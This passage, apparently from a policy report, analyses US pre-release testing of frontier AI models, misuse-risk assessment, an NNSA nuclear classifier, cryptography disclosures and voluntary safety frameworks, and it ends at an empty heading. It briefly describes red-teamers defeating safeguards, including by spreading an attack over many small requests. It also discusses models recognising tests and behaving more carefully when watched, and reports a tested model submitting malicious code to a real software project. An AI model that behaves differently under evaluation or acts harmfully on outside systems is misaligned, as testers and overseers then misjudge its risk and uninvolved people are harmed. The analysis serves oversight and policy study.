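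The US government has become more secretive about its model tests. In 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on individual models, including one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards the American testers mostly defeated with publicly known methods. In June 2026 administration officials told the US centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre still publishes guides to how it would test a model, but they contain nothing about particular models.

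### The order of 2 June 2026

Most of the June order concerns the defence of computer systems, including a clearinghouse for software flaws. The pre-release provisions fill a single section. CAISI had announced agreements on pre-deployment testing four weeks before the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray overlooked these agreements in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order's new elements are the NSA's authority and a staged release in which selected organisations get a model before the public does.

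The text, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five parts that matter here.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The definition does not consider biological or chemical capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The agreements with CAISI therefore remain the main American route for testing biological and chemical risks.

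A model's size also doesn't reliably show whether the federal definition covers it. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) predicted that the definition would probably not cover many more models than state laws do with their threshold of 10^26 operations. This may be right about the number, but a small model trained specifically for hacking could pass a test of cyber skill while using much less computation. In July, Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, which belongs to its Flash line of smaller, faster models.

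The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order sets no deadline for the decision and no procedure for appealing it. Developers may ask about a model still in development, and many will have to because the threshold is secret.

A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Many summaries, including EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, describe this as 30 days before public release. The difference affects launch planning, because public release comes after both the government's period and however long the partners have the model to themselves.

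The government and the developer choose the partners together, with the aim of supporting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The order contains no other criteria and no rule for disagreements between the two sides.

Under the last provision, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. People often call this a ban on mandatory licensing, but Congress could still create a licence requirement, and the government keeps every power it has under other laws, including the export controls it used against Fable 5 ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that wants a legal remedy for a leaked model has to find it in a separate contract or statute.

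### How the May draft differed

The Trump administration's interest in testing grew after Anthropic restricted the model Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. In early May, officials were considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

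Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR attributes the rejection to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

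Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical text. BGR found two notable changes. The signed text cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also formally added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted, whereas the draft had gone directly to the head of NIST.

Industry argued, reasonably, that a 90-day review would slow releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so the review would have taken about as long as the gap between the two models. The industry's other objections seem to have achieved little. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the government still sets the standard and the voluntary system could still become mandatory.

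### One imaginary model, day by day

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The government gets access on day 0. The sequence and the 30-day limit come from the order. The partners' period is taken from a real case described below, and the other durations are invented.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −21 | The developer asks the government whether Heron is likely to be a covered frontier model |
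| −20 to −8 | Officials run the classified benchmark on a late training version |
| −7 | The NSA's director designates Heron as covered; the developer learns the result, though perhaps not the threshold |
| 0 | The developer opens access to the commercial version and to one without cyber safeguards |
| 1 to 4 | Testers connect their tools and learn how to get good work out of the model |
| 5 to 13 | They set Heron to attack copies of real networks, and try to get round its safeguards |
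| 14 | They report that the safeguards fail when a user spreads an attack over many small requests |
| 15 to 21 | The developer retrains its filters; the two sides agree on twelve partners, among them a bank, a power company and a maker of operating systems |
| 22 to 28 | Testers attack the repaired version |
| 29 | They report that the repair stops most of the attacks, but not all |
| 30 | The government's period ends, and the partners receive Heron |
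| 31 to 42 | The partners use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems |
| 43 | The developer releases Heron to the public |

The process takes 64 days from the first request to the public release, and testers get only seven of those days with the version customers will use. A developer could give them more time by sharing earlier training versions or by starting on the safeguards sooner. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A prudent schedule would also leave a week or two for repairs.

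On day 29, the government knows that the repair is incomplete, but the order gives it no power to hold Heron back. Officials can explain the problem and ask the developer to wait. The developer might well agree, out of concern about the flaw or about what the officials could do next.

OpenAI faced a request of this kind in June 2026, before the framework was finished. On 26 June, it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to (The News International, *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*, 2026). About 20 government-approved partners got the model first (Constantin, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026), and the public launch followed on 9 July.

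Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). This differs from the order, under which the government and the developer are supposed to choose partners together. A delay of 13 days is modest, but a government that can decide which customers may use a product has much of the control that a licence would give it, without the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with a licence.

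### The unpublished framework

The order required the framework by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

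The administration decided to show the details only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether an allied government might qualify as a trusted partner. This makes it hard for a British bank or a German power company to plan, although both run the kind of systems that early access is supposed to protect.

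The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon released 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

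Outsiders can't say with confidence which releases have gone through the finished framework, because the government publishes no list of covered models and developers that take part need not announce it. The cases Forlini lists (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, and 3.5 Flash Cyber) all came before August, and companies have released several stronger models since then.

In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described a reported plan by officials to extend the framework to powerful models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The case for testing these models early is strong because nobody can recall published weights, while a company that sells access through its own servers can repair a safeguard after launch.

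### Is early access worth what it costs?

The main benefit of early access is that it gives defenders time to prepare. If a model can find flaws in banking software, banks are much better off finding them two weeks before criminals have the same tool. Developers also get a free examination by people who know which networks foreign spies have entered and how, and may then find it easier to sell to cautious customers.

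Thirty days is short for some kinds of test. A human uplift study would rarely fit, because it needs time to recruit and train participants and do laboratory work. Cyber tests are less affected, because much of the work can run automatically on simulated networks. The limit is therefore defensible for the order's narrow subject, but it would be a bad template for testing biological risks. That testing should begin while the AI model is still being trained.

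The current order gives the government no power to delay a release, but the government delayed GPT-5.6 by asking and removed Fable 5 from the market by using another law. The problem is that no published rule governs this considerable power. A narrow written power to postpone a release for a fixed number of days, with reasons given to the company and reviewable by a court, would be stronger on paper than the current order and would probably give developers more certainty.

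Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the framework. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worried it. Neither reason applies to the framework's rules on confidentiality or its criteria for choosing partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but is not a reason to withhold them.

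Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the Protect Democracy case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as honest mistakes that outsiders could have caught. The AI Now Institute wrote in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that, judging by what had leaked, the framework did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Publication would let others check that claim. It would also let a company refused trusted-partner status see whether officials had applied the same criteria to its rivals.

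The public also loses access to the test results. ABC News compares model testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" alone. A model report can't be as open as a crash report, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would show readers how to repeat it. But the British institute has shown that a testing body can publish useful findings after the company has fixed the flaw, or by leaving out the method.

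Developers have most reason to raise the danger of leaks. An unreleased model without safeguards is very valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, and every additional agency and partner adds people who might copy it or talk about it. The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and leaves the details to the framework. Latham & Watkins expected the limits on government access to weights to be a major factor in many developers' decisions about taking part. A sensible default would be for the company to keep the weights and the government to take a copy only for tests that involve classified material.

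Taken together, the arguments favour early testing, mostly because the flaws found in 2025 were real and the companies had not found them on their own. They give much less support to the way the United States now runs it. Developers should agree to the tests, disclose that a test took place and how long it lasted, and press the government to release the parts of the framework that contain no secrets.

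### What a test can miss

Even a well-funded tester with plenty of time depends on the quality of the available tests. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* argued in September 2026 that frontier models were exposing the limits of existing tests.

Recent models often state in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. A capable model can recognise a test without any plan to deceive, because test scenarios tend to have giveaways, such as invented company names or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would for a customer, the testers will underestimate the risk. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this than tests of behaviour, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. A failure is less informative, because the model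 may not have tried. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning, and compare the results with the company's records of real use.

A test can also do harm itself. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. The institute said that no harm resulted, and it later published an account. The conditions that allowed the accident also made the test informative, because testers learn the most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are off, and a live connection resembles ordinary use. Cutting the connection would prevent a repeat, but it would also give the model one more cue for distinguishing the test from ordinary use. Testers could instead build a convincing copy of the internet, which is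 expensive, or keep the real connection and have a person approve every action that reaches an outside system, which is slow when the whole test has to fit into 30 days.

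## Sharing assessments of misuse risk

A test can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but the danger also depends on who would use the model, what they could already do without it and what would stop them. To answer those questions, companies and governments have to tell each other things they would normally keep secret.

### How to build an assessment

The most detailed American guidance is NIST's voluntary draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It has seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the company managed them. The assessment itself consists of four steps.

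The developer begins with a threat profile, which describes the people who might misuse the model, the harm they could do, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete and which of those tasks the model would make easier. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated flaw-finding differently. NIST wants the profiles written before training, so the developer has to forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use. These forecasts can be fairly good, at least for coding scores, which are only loosely related to harm. In early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers projected that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos.

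The next step is to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive, realistic ones if the first tests can't rule out a danger. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model. If a real attacker would have more time or money than the testers did, they should allow for that when interpreting the results.

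The developer then estimates how much of the added risk the safeguards remove. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, tries to get past the safeguards. NIST recommends a team that is independent of the developer and knows at least as much about the model as an attacker would. A developer can make up for a team's lack of time or skill by giving it extra access or by splitting the task into parts. If the team attempts a harmless task in place of the real one, that task has to be at least as easy, because failure at a harder task would be falsely reassuring.

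Finally, the developer judges the remaining risk, considering how many people would attempt the harm, how bad it would be and which physical obstacles they would still face. The draft lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the law, so two companies could make the same assessment and reach opposite decisions about a release.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 criminal gangs try each year to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. A gang has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get into the network and disable the backups. With existing tools, the chances of success at these tasks are 50%, 20%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying them gives each gang a 2% chance of succeeding at all four, so an average of one attack succeeds each year.

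With a new model and no safeguards, the chances become 80%, 60%, 50% and 50%. Their product is 12%, or six attacks a year. Suppose that the safeguards stop four out of five gangs from using the model, and those four go back to their old tools. The average chance of success is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, or two attacks a year, which is one more than without the model.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on inputs the company may not have. If there are 500 gangs instead of 50, the model adds ten attacks a year. If there are 50 gangs but the safeguards stop only half of them, the model adds two and a half attacks a year.

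| Input | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| The number of gangs, and what they want | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Which task usually defeats them | Police and intelligence agencies, and security firms that investigate attacks |
| How well the model performs each task without safeguards | The company, and any testers it admits |
| How often users get past the safeguards | The company, from its usage records |
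| How quickly victims can recover | Hospitals, their suppliers and the agencies that help them |

The calculation also leaves out the benefit to defenders. If the hospital's software supplier uses the same model to repair flaws, the gangs may be less likely to find one. NIST asks developers to update their estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable, which is sensible but hard to do from inside an AI company.

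### NIST's unfinished draft

NIST published the first draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk in July 2024. The second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, followed in January 2025 and incorporated comments from more than 70 experts, according to Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of its basis, but Trump revoked that order within days. NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation has listed the draft as "processing consultation" since that day, in the entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

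Because of the delay, companies have no official American method for the whole assessment. The US centre's newer draft on uplift covers only one part. Developers can still follow the 2025 text, and most of it remains sound, but the government never adopted it.

### The nuclear classifier

Assessments of nuclear misuse risk are hard to share because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The best-documented attempt is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones.

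Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the NNSA, which began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about making a weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

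The two sides then had to check the classifier, but NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share customers' chats. Anthropic therefore used NNSA's examples to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the process.

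In the published test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

The classifier's errors were all misses, and they made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts but only 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless ones, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in twelve.

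In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. If there were a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and a hundred harmful ones, a false alarm rate of 3% would mean the classifier flagged 30,000 harmless conversations and about 95 harmful ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also describes Anthropic using the same set of artificial prompts to train and test the classifier. If so, the published figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

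When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it produced some false alarms by flagging conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system summarised several flagged conversations together and classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no error rates for real traffic.

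Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier is a good model for cooperation. NNSA provided a list of nuclear risk indicators without revealing its secrets, Anthropic built the classifier without handing over customer data, and both could check the result. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The main improvement needed is a larger test with many more harmless prompts, including hard-to-classify ones from students, historians and journalists.

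### Between companies

Companies often need the same warning, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and a customer banned by one developer can open an account with another.

All member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have signed its March 2025 information-sharing agreement, which covers three kinds of information: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety. Sharing is voluntary, and competition law limits what rivals may discuss.

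The Forum's best-known use so far is pooling evidence about distillation, which means using a model's answers to copy it. Pooling helps because someone collecting millions of answers can spread the requests over many accounts and several companies, so that no single company sees anything unusual. Distillation is also a safety concern because the copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

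A 2025 exercise is better evidence of whether rivals will share embarrassing information. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. It also found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. Each company let a competitor publish unflattering findings about products it was selling, which is more than the Forum's agreement requires.

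The Forum also does not include every frontier developer. xAI is not on its list of members, so a warning sent only to members would miss a developer whose models the US government considers important enough to test. Warnings about dangerous flaws should go to every developer whose models could have the same flaw, whether or not it has joined.

### From company to government

Several developers publish threat reports, which describe the misuse they have found and the accounts they have closed. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

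A public threat report reaches even defenders whom no government would think to brief. But the company that publishes it chooses which cases to include, wants to look vigilant, and can report only the misuse it noticed. A rising number of cases does not prove that misuse is rising, because better detection would produce the same increase. These reports would be more useful to governments if companies stated how many accounts they had examined as well as how many they had closed.

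Incident reports describe a company's own failures. California's SB 53 makes some of them compulsory, but most reporting to the federal government is voluntary. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI admitted in an August 2026 report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such an admission helps other developers check whether they would have reacted faster, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue OpenAI.

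Software flaws need a separate channel because they are numerous and someone outside the AI company usually has to fix them. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse for them. A clearinghouse collects reports from many sources, removes duplicates and sends each report to the people who can fix the flaw. Sorting matters more now that a model can find flaws faster than maintainers can read about them. Much of the world's free software depends on a few volunteers, who could be worse off with a thousand unsorted reports than with ten good ones.

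A collection of unrepaired software flaws is also a target for thieves, and its owner may be tempted to exploit them. American agencies have long had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw they know about or keep it for spying. Companies that report flaws to the government should send them to the software's maintainer at the same time, or insist that the government do so by a short deadline. Otherwise, flaws they reported for repair may be used in attacks instead.

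### From company to defenders

A developer can also give the model itself to defenders. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards, so these organisations had a head start of about two months.

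How much this was worth depends partly on how far ahead Mythos was. The Frontier Model Forum argued that the latest models' skills were in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Even if Mythos was on trend, there was still a case for a restricted release, because other developers would soon have had similar models and defenders had even more reason to start at once.

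Two months is far too little time to repair every affected system, even though it is long enough to find many flaws. A hospital, for example, may run equipment whose software nobody has updated for years. The choice of participants therefore matters more than their number. If the maker of a widely used operating system repairs a flaw, automatic updates can protect millions of users, whereas a bank that repairs its private software mostly protects its own customers. Anthropic could reasonably choose participants by how many other people depend on their code, but it has a commercial reason to favour good customers instead.

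OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made the general case for helping defenders in a joint letter in August. They predicted that attacks would become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, and urged decisive use of what they called the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A flaw in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, affects nearly everyone with an internet connection, not just the users of one program. Replacing the cryptography takes years. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found such flaws while testing unreleased models.

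Anthropic had already made two other cryptographic disclosures that year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies much of the planned replacement for today's encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that this time Anthropic consulted the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing.

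The third disclosure was much more secretive. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They did say that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the new American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

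The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. As Matishak and Martin pointed out, the NSA did not claim in its guidance that anyone had weakened those methods. It suggested longer keys for RSA, an older algorithm, as a stopgap where an upgrade was not yet possible.

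The timing caused confusion. Anthropic's lattice paper was two days old, and many readers could reasonably have assumed that the agencies meant it. They would then have concluded that the weakness was in the replacement, which the agencies were urging everyone to adopt sooner. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should move quickly.

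On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

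Australian officials and eight technology companies also backed a faster move to the new standards, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Everyone else had to plan with very little information. A German hospital or an Indian bank, for example, could not tell which of its systems used the affected algorithms, and so which to replace first. One of the more useful details came from the news site Bloomingbit, whose article *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a report that the findings do not break a standard used in online finance.

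Independent cryptographers could not check the December findings either, because outsiders had neither the code nor a proof. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post from July, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because researchers can hand over the code and let anyone watch it recover a key. Attacks that only make code-breaking somewhat faster are harder to verify, since experts have to check that a formal proof establishes the right statement.

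### Was so much secrecy justified?

Withholding the method was right because a working attack on cryptography in daily use would help criminals immediately, while most defenders would need months or years to respond. Telling a government first was also reasonable, since no company can order a military to change the encryption on its networks or brief an ally through classified channels.

Withholding the names of the algorithms for long is harder to justify, because defenders need them to decide what to replace first. The NSA has also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, so every month of delay exposes more data even if nobody can exploit the weakness today. However, naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and good mathematicians with strong models might then find the weakness themselves. A fair compromise would be to brief the makers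 of the main browsers, operating systems and payment networks in all affected countries, and to set a public date for naming the algorithms.

The companies could also prove the date of a finding without publishing an attack. They could post a digital fingerprint of each finding on the day they report it. Once the document is published, anyone could confirm the date by comparing it with the fingerprint. This would show how long each government had known about a weakness before the public did.

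Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported on 7 December that the NSA had gone further and told the companies to stop such work while it considered tighter restrictions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the possible rules include security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial users can do.

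A brief halt could reduce the chance of a leak while the most exposed systems change over, but a long one would be a mistake. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in their joint statement, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried to break it and failed, and a long halt would remove some of the best-equipped people from that effort. A company also has less reason to report its next discovery promptly if it expects to lose the right to continue its research as a result.

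### What sharing can cost

Dangerous findings can leak, just as unreleased models can. It helps a great deal to share only what the recipient needs. NNSA did this with its list of indicators. Similarly, a defender fixing a flaw needs to know where it is but rarely needs a working attack.

Companies also worry that a candid report will become evidence against them, especially because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead Trump's AI task force. A lawyer would probably advise them to report as little as the law allows. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported in time. AI companies could have similar protection for the report itself. They should not have immunity for the underlying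 conduct, because a company could then escape responsibility for a reckless release by reporting it.

Customers have more to lose than the companies do, and they usually have no say in what companies share. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. If a company passes every flagged conversation to a government, even an error rate that looks tiny in a test can expose thousands of innocent people, as the calculation for the nuclear classifier shows. Companies should share patterns of misuse freely. They should share identifiable conversations rarely, and only if a human reviewer has found a specific danger or a court has ordered it.

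The advantage to one country is the hardest of these drawbacks to avoid. American companies have good reasons to report first to the American government, which can compel them and has the most expertise. But the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about an undisclosed weakness helps it do both. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of Europe's security. They have some grounds for this fear, since in 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after years of suspicion that it contained a back door.

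No public evidence shows that the NSA has exploited the December findings, but foreign governments can't rule it out, and a company that sells to them will have to address their suspicion. Developers could reduce that suspicion by agreeing with the US government, before the next discovery, on a maximum delay before telling allied governments and the makers of affected products. Such a limit would be much harder to negotiate once there is a valuable secret to protect.

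Finally, the channels for sharing concentrate on national security. NIST's draft lists sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people among the harms of misuse, but its two appendices on specific risks cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The clearinghouse is for software flaws, and NNSA's expertise is nuclear. Some other harms have their own channels. American law, for instance, requires online services to report child abuse images to a national centre. But AI companies and government have no comparable exchange for fraud or fake intimate images of adults, which hurt people every day. The same four-step assessment would work for these harms, and would often be easier because the police and victims' groups have records of thousands of real cases, and few of those records are classified.

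## Voluntary industry frameworks and whether companies keep them

Frontier developers do most of their testing and information sharing under promises they could withdraw. Since 2023 they have put many of these promises into shared frameworks, in which several companies agree to the same safety measures. Courts don't enforce these frameworks, and their value depends largely on whether outsiders can tell if a company has kept its promises. Outsiders can't check much of what the companies have promised.

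| Framework | Signers | Main promises | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Published reports, rewards for finding flaws, tools for marking AI content |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back a model that can't stay below them | Whether the framework exists and what it contains |
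| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, testing, secure data and infrastructure, transparency, research | Little beyond what each company chooses to publish |
| The Accord, September 2026 | 6 American companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Whether a company has announced a team, an auditor and a roadmap |

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

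Officials and companies were talking well before the first voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI attended a meeting in May 2023, and a later one on cybersecurity took place at the companies' request. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

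The signers promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore didn't apply to products a company was already selling, and it might never apply to a company some way behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best one, so it reached future models from companies behind the leaders but still left out existing products. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in July 2023 that some of the promises called for outside oversight,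 but none specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged in May 2024, are more demanding. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds, which are levels of risk the company would consider intolerable without adequate protection. For example, a model might cross a threshold if it gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company also has to explain how it will find out whether a model is near a threshold, which protections it will add, and what it will do if they are not enough. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

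Each company sets its own thresholds, if possible with advice from its home government and others it trusts. It may withhold details from the public when disclosure would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. The promise to share those details privately mentions home governments, so Anthropic probably did not breach it in September 2026 when it declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

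In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Many of the commitments would be familiar to Western developers, such as setting up safety teams, attacking their own models to find weaknesses, securing their data and computing infrastructure, being more open about their models, and researching the safety of advanced systems. But the companies did not promise to set thresholds for catastrophic risk or to stop if they crossed one. "Voluntary" also means something different in China, where companies already have to register public chatbots with a regulator and may not feel free to refuse an alliance so close to a ministry.

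### The Accord's four layers

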